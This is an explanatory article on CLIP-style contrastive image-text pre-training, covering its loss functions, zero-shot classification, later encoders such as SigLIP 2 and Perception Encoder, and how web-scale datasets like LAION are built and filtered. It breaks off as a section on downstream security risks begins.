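# CLIP-style image-text pre-training at web scale, and the security risks of reusing one encoder in many systems

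## How a model learns to match images with text

Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, or CLIP, is a method of training neural networks on images and the text that accompanies them on the web. OpenAI introduced it in 2021 and released the trained networks. A CLIP-style model's only task during training is to match many images with their captions. Networks that do this well can also recognise objects, places, printed words and actions without being taught each one separately, and developers have used them to build image search, classifiers, image generators and chat assistants. Because so many systems use the same few networks, a flaw in one network, whether accidental or planted, can reach products whose makers never saw the training data.

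### Image-text pairs, encoders and embeddings

Each training example pairs an image with text from the same web page, such as a caption, a title or the description that web authors add for blind readers. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million such pairs. Most image recognition at the time relied on people sorting photographs into a fixed list of categories. ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 1.28 million training photographs labelled with 1,000 categories, and a classifier trained on it can choose only among those categories. Web text isn't limited to a fixed list, and developers don't have to pay people to label the images.

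An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. CLIP trains one encoder for images and one for text, both starting from random weights. For images, Radford and colleagues tried convolutional networks (ResNets) and Vision Transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and combine information across them through a stack of layers. Their best model, ViT-L/14, is a large (L) Vision Transformer with patches 14 pixels wide. The text encoder is a transformer like those in language models, with 63 million parameters at its base size, and it takes at most 76 word-pieces of text. A final linear layer in each encoder makes the image and text embeddings the same length.

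Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings, each a list of numbers, point in the same direction. The model scales each list to length 1, multiplies the lists number by number, and adds up the products. For the toy embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which already have length 1, the result is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Before training, the cosine between a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog on a beach" depends on the model's random initial weights. Training has to make that cosine high and the cosine between the same photograph and "quarterly sales figures" low.

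CLIP encodes images and text separately, and compares them only by taking the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Anyone can therefore use either encoder alone, or compute the embeddings of a million images once and store them.

### The contrastive loss

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is, and training consists of changing the weights so that it falls. The contrastive loss falls when matching pairs become more similar and mismatched ones less so. For a batch of $N$ image-text pairs it reads:

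$$
L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]
$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th image and $y_i$ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1, so that $x_i\cdot y_j$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that divides every cosine. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$ among all $N$ captions. The second is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$ among all $N$ images. The loss is called symmetric because it includes both directions. Softmax produces these probabilities by exponentiating each scaled cosine and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The negative logarithm of a probability is 0 when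 the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Dividing by $2N$ averages these negative logarithms over both directions and all $N$ pairs in the batch.

Radford and colleagues trained with $N$ = 32,768. Each step draws that many pairs and crops a random square from each image. The encoders turn every image and caption into an embedding, and the cosines between all image embeddings and all caption embeddings form a square table of just over a billion entries, with the true pairs along its diagonal. Dividing the cosines by the temperature and applying the softmax along rows and columns gives the loss. Backpropagation then calculates how much each weight in either encoder contributed to the loss, and the optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. A model that guesses at random gives each caption a probability of 1 in 32,768, which corresponds to a loss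 of 10.4. Going through the 400 million pairs 32 times takes about 390,000 steps, and the largest Vision Transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors.

Suppose that in a batch of three image-caption pairs, one image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with the other two.

| Caption | Cosine | Probability at temperature 0.07 | Probability at temperature 0.01 |
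|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.99995 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00005 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.000000002 |

At temperature 0.07 the image's loss is $-\log 0.77$, or 0.26. At 0.01 it is practically zero. Both columns use the same embeddings, so the lower loss doesn't mean the encoders are better. The temperature sets how far the right caption must lead the others for the loss to be small. It also determines which images and captions affect training most, because the loss pushes each wrong caption away with a force proportional to its probability. At 0.07 the second caption gets about four times the push of the third. At 0.01 this image contributes almost nothing to training, and the model learns from images in the batch for which some wrong caption nearly ties with the right one or beats it.

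Large batches make a low temperature necessary. Suppose the same image, with a cosine of 0.30 to its correct caption, is compared with 32,767 wrong captions that all score 0.10. At temperature 0.07, the correct caption's probability drops to about 0.0005 because the wrong captions' small terms add up in the denominator. At 0.01, it stays above 0.999. For the correct caption to reach a probability of one half, its cosine must exceed the others by 0.73 at temperature 0.07, but by only 0.10 at 0.01. Radford and colleagues let training adjust the temperature along with the weights, starting at 0.07, and found that they had to stop it from falling below 0.01 to keep training stable.

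A larger batch also makes matching harder, because more of its captions are similar. The caption "a dog" is enough to pick out the dog among three random captions, but a batch of 32,768 will include other dogs, so the model must use details such as the breed, the beach or the lettering on the collar. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, give this as the reason for doubling their batch from 32,000 to 64,000. Scores rose by 0.6 points on ImageNet and by an average of 1.1 points on six ImageNet-style test sets. Their model also went through twice as many examples in that comparison, so the larger batch may account for only part of the gain.

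The loss counts every other caption in the batch as wrong, even one that describes the image well. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) calls this assumption noisy and imperfect. The loss also counts the caption that came with the image as right, whoever wrote it, which is how poisoned pairs can influence the model.

### Why matching and not captioning

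OpenAI first trained a network to write image captions, but it learned too slowly. Radford and colleagues report that a transformer that predicted captions word by word used twice as much computation as the image network it was attached to. It also learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a much simpler model that predicted which words appeared in the caption, ignoring their order. Keeping the simpler text model but training it to match images with captions, instead of predicting the words, made learning another four times faster. Together, the two changes made learning about twelve times faster.

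Radford and colleagues attribute the advantage of matching over captioning to the fact that the exact words beside an image are close to unpredictable. The same photograph of a bridge might appear with the bridge's name, a holiday greeting or a complaint about the weather, and a captioning model uses its capacity to guess which. A matching model only needs to score the true text above the alternatives. Radford and colleagues trace the loss to a 2016 paper by Sohn and describe CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT, a system for medical images. Their contribution was mostly scale, which the choice of objective made practical.

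The twelvefold figure applies only to accuracy on ImageNet without labelled examples, at the model sizes of 2020. Captioning may still teach a network something useful, and several current training recipes use it again as a second task.

### Zero-shot classification

Zero-shot classification means classifying an image by finding the class description whose embedding is closest, with no training on that task. To sort photographs of pets by breed, for example:

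1. Write a sentence for each breed, such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet."
2. Run the sentences through the text encoder and store the embeddings.
3. Run a new photograph through the image encoder.
4. Compute its cosine similarity with each stored embedding, divide by the temperature and apply the softmax. The breed with the highest probability is the answer.

CLIP can classify images using written descriptions because this repeats its training task. Radford and colleagues point out that each training step can be seen as a classification problem with 32,768 classes, each with one example and a description as its label. Adding a class only requires writing another description. The classifier consists entirely of the embeddings of these descriptions, so whoever writes them defines the classes.

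The wording of the text for each class affects accuracy. Class names alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and a boxer may be a dog or an athlete. Single words were also rare in the training text, where most captions were sentences. Putting the class name into "A photo of a ..." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Radford and colleagues then wrote 80 such templates ("a photo of a big ...", "a photo of a small ..."), averaged the 80 text embeddings for each class, and gained another 3.5 points. The averaging is done once, before any images are classified, so classifying an image takes no more computation than with a single template.

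With its prompt set, the best CLIP model correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs. The previous zero-shot attempt, Visual N-Grams from 2017, had reached 11.5%. Radford and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison of the methods, because CLIP had ten times the data and probably over a thousand times the training computation.

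The same model was weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in tissue slides, counting objects, reading German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. People without training can do some of these tasks easily. On most datasets, its zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 percentage points lower than that of a classifier trained on the same embeddings with labelled examples.

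### Linear probes

That last comparison uses a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of an encoder that is left unchanged. The experimenter runs every labelled image through the encoder once, keeps the embeddings, and fits a weighted sum of their numbers for each class. A linear classifier can do very little on its own, so it succeeds only if the embeddings can already be separated into classes by straight boundaries. Radford and colleagues preferred this test to retraining the whole network because retraining can repair an encoder's shortcomings and so hide them.

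A probe trained on CLIP's embeddings beat one trained on the embeddings of the strongest ImageNet model in the comparison, a version of EfficientNet, on 21 of 27 datasets. The largest gains were in reading text in images, recognising places and recognising actions in video. On ImageNet, the CLIP probe reached 85.4% accuracy, 9.2 points above CLIP's zero-shot accuracy.

The 9.2-point gain from fitting the probe to ImageNet hardly carried over to other test sets. Some variants of ImageNet show the same kinds of object as sketches, as artworks or from odd angles, and ordinary ImageNet models are much less accurate on them than on ImageNet itself. Zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of that gap. Fitting the probe to ImageNet's photographs slightly lowered average accuracy on the variants, with a drop of 4.7 points on the set of artworks and other renditions. Only ImageNetV2, whose makers had closely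 followed the original ImageNet's construction process, showed a clear gain. Radford and colleagues offer no firm explanation for these results, and they leave open whether CLIP's robustness comes from the variety of its data, from learning from language, or from never having trained on ImageNet.

### Scoring each pair alone: the sigmoid loss

The softmax makes each pair's loss depend on every other pair in the batch, because each denominator sums over a whole row or column. When hundreds of chips share a batch, they must exchange all their embeddings before any of them can finish the calculation. Zhai and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the denominators by training their model, SigLIP, to classify each combination of image and caption as a match or not.

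$$
L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}
$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ and caption $j$ are a true pair and −1 if not. The factor $t$ multiplies the cosine, so it has the same role as $1/\tau$. The bias $b$ adds the same amount to every score. Training adjusts both $t$ and $b$. The function $1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid, which turns any score $u$ into a probability.

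The bias is there because almost all the image-caption pairs in a batch are mismatched. In a batch of 32,768, each image has one matching caption and 32,767 that don't match. Without a bias, an untrained model would give every pair a match probability of about 50%, and the first training steps would make very large updates to correct that error. Zhai and colleagues start with $t=10$ and $b=-10$, so a cosine similarity of zero gives a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 32,768.

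In the earlier example, the image had cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 with its captions. If training has brought $t$ to 100 and $b$ to −25, the scores are 5, −5 and −15, and the sigmoid probabilities are 0.993, 0.007 and nearly zero. If a fourth caption is wrong but has a cosine of 0.35, the softmax at temperature 0.01 gives it almost all of the probability, and the right caption's share drops from over 0.999 to 0.007. Under the sigmoid, the right caption stays at 0.993 and the wrong one incurs a large loss of its own. The softmax probability of a caption depends on the cosines of the other captions, while the sigmoid loss treats each pair separately and pushes right pairs above a fixed threshold, here a cosine of 0.25, and wrong pairs below it.

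The difference largely disappears when people use the finished encoders for zero-shot classification. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which a softmax over the candidate classes turns SigLIP's scores into probabilities too. The bias cancels out in the softmax because it adds the same amount to every class's score.

The sigmoid version needs less memory because each chip can work through its share of the pairs in pieces and add up the results. Four of Google's TPU chips could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs, compared with 2,048 for the softmax version. This let Zhai and colleagues test batches of up to one million, in a variant that trains a text encoder against a frozen image encoder. Larger batches helped less than people had assumed. In runs that trained both encoders, sigmoid models did best at a batch size of about 32,000. Softmax models did best at about 98,000, with no better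 results, and both kinds of model got worse at 307,000. With captions in over 100 languages, raising the batch size from 32,000 to 240,000 left ImageNet accuracy flat and lowered average retrieval across 36 languages from 34.9% to 32.7%.

### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

Groups outside OpenAI first caught up by scaling up the original CLIP method. LAION's *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP* describes a model trained on two billion public image-text pairs, with a batch size of 160,000, on 512 to 760 processors. Since 2025, the leading open encoders have come from Google DeepMind and Meta.

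SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss and adds other training tasks. A small text generator, which the developers discard after training, learns to caption images from the encoder's output and to locate described objects. In the last fifth of training, the encoder also learns to produce the same features from part of an image as from the whole, and to fill in the features of hidden patches. These tasks are meant to teach the encoder where things are in an image, which a single similarity score for the whole image hardly requires. At equal size and with the same number of patches, CLIP's ViT-L reaches 75.5% on ImageNet without labelled examples, the first SigLIP 80.5% and SigLIP 2 82.5%. Most of the seven-point gain therefore came with the first SigLIP, before the extra tasks were added, though the training data changed along with the loss. The developers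 deliberately kept the same architecture for SigLIP 2 so that users can swap in the new weights and tokenizer without changing the rest of a system.

Bolya and colleagues at Meta kept the plain contrastive loss for their Perception Encoder and tuned nearly everything else. They trained on low-resolution images first and higher-resolution ones later, used heavier random cropping and a batch size of 131,000, and finished with a short round on 22 million videos with machine-written captions. The largest version scores 85.4%, which CLIP reached in 2021 only with a linear probe and 1.28 million labels. They also found that the most useful features for tasks such as locating objects or answering questions are in the network's middle layers, not its final embedding.

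*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, changes the training data and as little else as possible. It uses image-text pairs in all the web's languages, 44% of them English. Earlier multilingual models did worse in English than English-only models, and at the size of CLIP's ViT-L the worldwide data also lowered English accuracy, by 0.7 points. With the larger ViT-H, and a batch 2.3 times larger so that training still included as many English pairs as before, the worldwide data raised English accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3%. On ImageNet with class names translated into 280 languages, the model scores 50.2%, against 40.8% for a SigLIP 2 model of comparable size.

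| Encoder | Loss | Pairs seen in training | Image width (pixels) | Zero-shot ImageNet | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | Softmax | 13 billion | 336 | 76.2% | Radford and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2 g/16 (2025) | Sigmoid, plus captioning and image-only tasks | 40 billion | 384 | 85.0% | Tschannen and colleagues |
| Perception Encoder G (2025) | Softmax, plus masking | 86 billion | 448 | 85.4% | Bolya and colleagues |
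| MetaCLIP 2 ViT-H/14 (2025) | Softmax | 29 billion | 224 | 81.3% | Chuang and colleagues |

The difference between the top two models is too small to support strong conclusions. The Perception Encoder also has a larger image encoder than SigLIP 2, with 1.9 billion parameters to 1.1 billion, and takes in larger images. CoCa, a proprietary model, scores 86.3% in the comparison by Bolya and colleagues, so 85.4% is not the highest figure on record. Bolya and colleagues suspect that JFT-3B, an internal Google dataset used for the proprietary results, is tuned for ImageNet.

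By 2026, ImageNet accuracy had become a poor guide to which tasks an encoder does well. *TIPSv2* (2026), which introduces a newer family of encoders, tests SigLIP 2 on zero-shot segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to a named object). The largest SigLIP 2 model did worst on all three test sets, and the smallest, with less than a tenth as many parameters, did best on two. TIPSv2 changes the hidden-patch task so that visible patches also count towards the loss, and it trains its encoders on machine-written captions of varying detail. *TIPSv2* reports that these encoders generally match or outperform other recent ones and are strongest at segmentation.

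Enlarging the text encoder seems to help little. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy depended less on the text encoder than on the image encoder, and Bolya and colleagues saw no benefit from scaling up the text encoder. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, but the model card for that work, *clip asymmetry* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026), lists a batch size of 256 and a dataset of about 12 million pairs. It is an open question whether the harm persists when both are a hundred times larger.

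A vision-language model, a language model that receives image embeddings and answers in text, uses only the image encoder and not the text encoder. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by how well such models perform with them on eleven benchmarks, and versions of SigLIP 2 take the first nine places. The top version is a mid-sized one that has 400 million parameters and takes 512-pixel images. It scores half a point higher than the largest version.

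## What web-scale data adds

The encoders compared above differ in their training data as well as their loss. Most of the text in that data is alt text, the image description meant for blind readers, which search engines also index. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text, and 10.9% of those that did had something useless, such as "text" or "blank". Some page authors also fill the field with keywords to attract search engines. The builders of the best-known web datasets have made very different choices about how much of this text to discard.

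### Search terms and light filters

OpenAI first considered YFCC100M, an existing collection of 100 million items from the photo site Flickr. Many of the titles were camera filenames, and only 15 million photographs had an English title or description in natural language. Radford and colleagues therefore collected their own image-text pairs, using a list of 500,000 search terms. The list included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, word pairs that occur together unusually often, the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles, and the entries of WordNet, a database of English concepts. They collected at most 20,000 pairs whose text included a given term, which kept a few very common words from filling the dataset. The 400 million pairs average 800 per term, so most terms must have fallen far short of the cap.

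OpenAI has not released these pairs, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most replications use open datasets instead. Xu and colleagues at Meta came closest to the original method with MetaCLIP. According to Hong and colleagues, the Meta team reconstructed the list of search terms to replicate OpenAI's data.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) at Google describe ALIGN, a model trained on 1.8 billion English image-text pairs with very little cleaning, in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*. They removed pornography, images whose shorter side was under 200 pixels, and near-copies of test images. They also discarded alt text that was shared by more than ten images (such as "1920x1080"), had fewer than three words or more than twenty, or included a very rare word. None of these rules checks whether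 the text describes the image. ALIGN still reached 76.4% on ImageNet without labelled examples, compared with 76.2% for CLIP.

Jia and colleagues tested how far quantity makes up for noise by training the same model on small random samples of their data and on Conceptual Captions, a heavily cleaned set of about 3 million pairs. They measured how often the model ranked a correct caption first for photographs from COCO, a standard captioning benchmark. They also measured how often an ImageNet test photograph had the same label as the training photograph with the closest embedding.

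| Training data | Pairs | Correct caption ranked first | Nearest ImageNet photograph has the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (cleaned) | 3 million | 18.9% | 48.7% |
| ALIGN sample | 3 million | 8.1% | 41.3% |
| ALIGN sample | 6 million | 15.8% | 47.9% |
| ALIGN sample | 12 million | 23.8% | 51.4% |

Cleaned data gives much better results than the same amount of noisy data, but four times as many noisy pairs are enough to overtake it, and noisy pairs are easy to collect. The benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. Training on all of the ALIGN data instead of a tenth of it raised a large model's caption score by 3.4 points and a small model's by 0.7.

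### How LAION filters the web with CLIP

LAION, an open research community, built its datasets by using OpenAI's finished model to judge new pairs. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, released 413 million pairs. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, followed with 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text. Their source is Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of about three billion web pages roughly every month. For LAION-5B the procedure ran as follows:

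1. LAION's software goes through the code of the archived pages and extracts the web address and alt text of every image that has both.
2. A language detector sorts the texts into English, other languages and unclear cases, which are often names of products or places.
3. About 300 small rented machines download the images. Each handles 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that pace, 50 billion images take four to six months.
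4. The software drops pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with redundant and potentially malicious files.
5. CLIP's ViT-B/32, a small version of the model, computes an embedding for each image and each text. English pairs stay if their cosine similarity is at least 0.28. For the rest, a multilingual version of CLIP does the same with a cut-off of 0.26.
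6. Other classifiers mark pornographic, offensive and watermarked images. LAION mostly leaves these in, with their marks, so that users can choose.

The similarity test in step 5 does most of the work. It removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates. For the earlier dataset LAION had set the cut-off at 0.3 after looking at examples. What LAION published is a list of web addresses, texts and scores, and users download the images themselves. (LAION withdrew the 5B list in December 2023 after a researcher found unlawful images among the links.)

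The cosine threshold of 0.28 is close to the average score of the pairs that pass it, about 0.33. To study what produces a high score, Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text detector over nearly two billion LAION images. They found printed text in 54.6% of the images. In a third of all the images, at least one word of the caption also appeared in the picture, as on a book cover or an advertisement. Painting over the printed text lowered the average score of images with text from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas whose shapes were taken from other images lowered it only to 0.326. The filter therefore favours images that contain words from their own captions. CLIP models that Lin and colleagues trained on subsets rich in such pairs became good at spotting text but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks.

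### What more data contributes

LAION's data made it possible to measure in public how accuracy grows with scale. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained CLIP models of five sizes on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs. Each run went through 3, 13 or 34 billion examples in total, repeating pairs where necessary. Because the largest models were so expensive, they tried only some of the combinations. To the best models at each level of computation they fitted a power law:

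$$
E=\beta C^{\alpha}
$$

$E$ is the error rate, $C$ the total training computation, and $\beta$ a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the error falls. With an exponent of −0.11, ten times the computation multiplies the error by $10^{-0.11} \approx 0.78$, a 22% reduction. Halving the error would take about 550 times the computation. Cherti and colleagues also fitted OpenAI's models, which have the same architectures but different training data.

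| Task | Exponent, OpenAI data | Error cut per tenfold computation | Exponent, LAION data | Error cut per tenfold computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | −0.16 | 31% | −0.11 | 22% |
| Shifted versions of ImageNet | −0.24 | 42% | −0.13 | 26% |
| Image search on COCO | −0.05 | 11% | −0.08 | 17% |
| Image search on Flickr30K | −0.10 | 21% | −0.19 | 35% |

As training scales up, classification improves faster with OpenAI's data and search improves faster with LAION's. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each dataset was selected. They ruled out batch size, which changed results by half a point at most. OpenAI's search terms may have brought its data closer to ImageNet, which is plausible because ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet. Filtering by image-text similarity may have suited LAION's data to search, which ranks results by the same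 measure. Cherti and colleagues did not test either explanation, and the scaling exponents for OpenAI's data come from very few models.

More pairs help only if training lasts long enough to use them. The two smallest models did no better with 2 billion pairs than with 400 million until training reached 34 billion examples. ViT-L/14 stopped improving on 400 million pairs after 13 billion examples and needed the larger set to improve further. The gain was still modest. Schuhmann and colleagues report that with 34 billion examples, ViT-L/14 reached 73.9% on ImageNet from 400 million pairs and 75.4% from 2 billion.

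Google DeepMind has since built a dataset fifty times as large. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs and removed only harmful images and personal data. They trained SigLIP models on the full dataset, a random tenth of it and a random hundredth. Every model in the comparison trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the smallest dataset was repeated 100 times and the largest was used once. The accuracies below are for their biggest model. Dollar Street is a set of photographs of household objects from around the world.

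| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| COCO, correct caption ranked first | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Landmarks, zero-shot | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Dollar Street, naming the place from ten labelled examples each | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs made a statistically significant difference on tests of cultural diversity, but not on the usual benchmarks, which consist mostly of Western images. Search also improved more in languages that are rare in the data, such as Telugu (0.036%), than in common ones. When Wang and colleagues used the encoders in a vision-language model, they saw no consistent gain from the larger datasets.

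### What filtering contributes and removes

In DataComp, a research competition on data filtering, entrants start with a common pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs and try to select the subset that trains the best model. According to Hong and colleagues, the organisers tried many selection methods, including rules about caption length and image size, and their best one used CLIP scores. Its basic version keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity between image and caption.

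A better CLIP model doesn't necessarily make a better filter. LAION's developers expected that replacing ViT-B/32 with the larger ViT-L/14 would improve their data, but *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) found that a filter with higher ImageNet accuracy sometimes selects data that trains worse models, evidently because judging whether a caption fits an image is a different skill from classifying photographs.

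Filtering by CLIP score also changes which groups of people are represented in the data. Hong and colleagues compared DataComp's pool before and after filtering, using the images, texts and websites to infer which groups each image-text pair concerned. The filter discarded pairs related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates than others, and it kept more from Western countries than from elsewhere. Some of the groups it cut most were already scarce in the pool.

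Wang and colleagues measured the effect on trained models by cutting their web data to 5 billion English pairs three times, using CLIP, a classifier trained on their own data, and random selection. CLIP's selection gave the best results on Western benchmarks, but both filters did worse than random selection on tests of cultural diversity. Tuning a filter on ImageNet, as is usual, would not reveal that loss. Balancing the data can partly make up for scarcity. When Wang and colleagues raised seven rare languages from a combined 0.8% of the data to 1% each, search clearly improved in those languages and got slightly worse in common ones.

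### Robustness and where it comes from

Models that do better on ImageNet usually also do better on its variants, such as the sketches and artworks, so a high score there may reflect only general accuracy. Effective robustness corrects for this:

$$
\rho = A_{\text{shifted}} - h(A_{\text{ordinary}})
$$

$A_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the model's accuracy on ImageNet, and $A_{\text{shifted}}$ is its accuracy on a changed test set. The function $h$ is a curve fitted to many standard ImageNet models that predicts $A_{\text{shifted}}$ from $A_{\text{ordinary}}$. Suppose that standard models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 45% on sketches. A new model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 60% on sketches then has an effective robustness of 15 points. Zero-shot CLIP closed much of the gap on these variants and lies far above the curve.

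In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues investigated what makes CLIP robust to distribution shifts. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), summarize the answer as the diversity of the training data. If so, learning from language matters mainly because it lets developers train on varied web images that nobody has labelled.

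LAION's replications fit this account. The models below use OpenAI's architectures and learn from captions in the same way, but they were trained on different image-text pairs. ObjectNet is a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions.

| Model and training data | ImageNet | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 63.3% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 62.9% | 49.4% | 43.9% |
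| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 75.6% | 59.6% | 69.0% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 72.8% | 59.6% | 59.9% |

LAION's pairs raise the smaller model's accuracy on sketches by seven points while hardly changing its accuracy on ImageNet. They lower the larger model's accuracy by nine points on ObjectNet and by less than three on ImageNet. So the choice of web data alone can shift robustness by several points, and in different directions for different kinds of image. This comparison can't show how much language contributes, because every model in it learned from language.

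### Frequent and rare concepts

If diverse data explains CLIP's robustness, it may explain zero-shot classification too. A model trained on thousands of captioned pictures of boxer dogs has already seen examples of the breed before it is tested on pet photographs. To test how much this matters, Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets occur in the training data. They counted an image-text pair only if the caption contained the word for the concept and an image-tagging model detected the concept in the picture. They then compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models trained on datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs.

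Accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its number of training examples. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds a certain number of points, the next gain of that size takes 10,000 examples, and the one after it 100,000. Over two-thirds of concepts hardly occur in the data, which puts them at the low end of this trend. Concept counts also correlate strongly across datasets, at 0.63 to 0.97, so collecting web data in a different way tends to leave the same concepts rare.

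CLIP is more accurate on concepts that appear often in its training data. This may be partly because frequent concepts have more training images that resemble the test images, but that does not seem to be the full explanation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that CLIP's accuracy rises with that resemblance. Udandarao and colleagues used the Mayilvahanan team's method to remove the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy dropped sharply, which confirms that similarity matters, but it still rose with concept frequency. The same relation appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

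*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* tested 40 CLIP models on 290 of the rarest concepts in web-scale pre-training data, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Some of that drop may come from difficulty rather than rarity, because a tropical kingbird is also hard to tell from other birds.

CLIP's defenders argue that zero-shot classification can be useful even for concepts the model has already seen, and that copied test images don't explain its scores. Cherti and colleagues found little or no overlap between LAION's data and their test sets, though their check was simple. ObjectNet consists of photos that people were paid to take of objects at home, so its images were probably never in Common Crawl, and CLIP's ViT-L/14 still scores 69.0% on it. This is evidence against memorised test images, but it doesn't rule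 out an effect of concept frequency, since household objects are common on the web. Larger models also do better on rare concepts than their ImageNet scores would suggest. Among the larger models tested, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

The 100-billion-pair experiment supports the critics on how much data rare concepts require. Each tenfold increase in data raised the Dollar Street score by about 5.5 points, while the ImageNet score rose by 4.0 points with the first increase and 0.7 with the second. Total training was the same throughout, so these gains came from training on different examples, not from training on a concept more often.

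Some tasks stay difficult at any of these scales. Besides the satellite images and traffic signs mentioned earlier, Cherti and colleagues list handwritten digits, house numbers, surface textures and car models among the tasks on which zero-shot models do poorly. Further training on labelled examples greatly improves performance on these tasks. Wang and colleagues found that even a hundredfold increase in web data didn't help models identify types of tissue in colorectal slides. Using ten labelled examples per type, the error was 25.2% after pre-training on 1 billion pairs and 25.9% after pre-training on 100 billion.

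### The cost of looking at every pair

Jia and colleagues argue that costly curation kept earlier datasets small, which held back the models trained on them. Schuhmann and colleagues call human control of LAION-5B "intractable". At five seconds per pair, a hundred people working full time would take nearly three years to look once at 400 million pairs, about 40 years for LAION-5B, and some 350 years for the 50 billion candidates it came from. A wealthy company could pay for the review of 400 million pairs, but it would have to pay again for every new crawl, and each pair would get only a glance. Developers who insisted on human review would have to use far fewer pairs and give up the rare concepts and variety they went to the web for. Instead, developers train on pairs that only software has checked, and anyone who can publish a web page can supply one.

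## How one encoder comes to serve many systems, and where an attacker can reach it

A downstream system is any classifier, search tool, filter or assistant built on a pre-trained encoder. CLIP's image and text encoders also work separately, so some downstream systems use only one. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) sorts these systems by the output they use: image embeddings, text embeddings, or the image-text score (the scaled cosine similarity of the two). The type of output matters for security because a system that uses only one encoder's embeddings can't inherit a flaw in the other encoder.

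### What each kind of system reads

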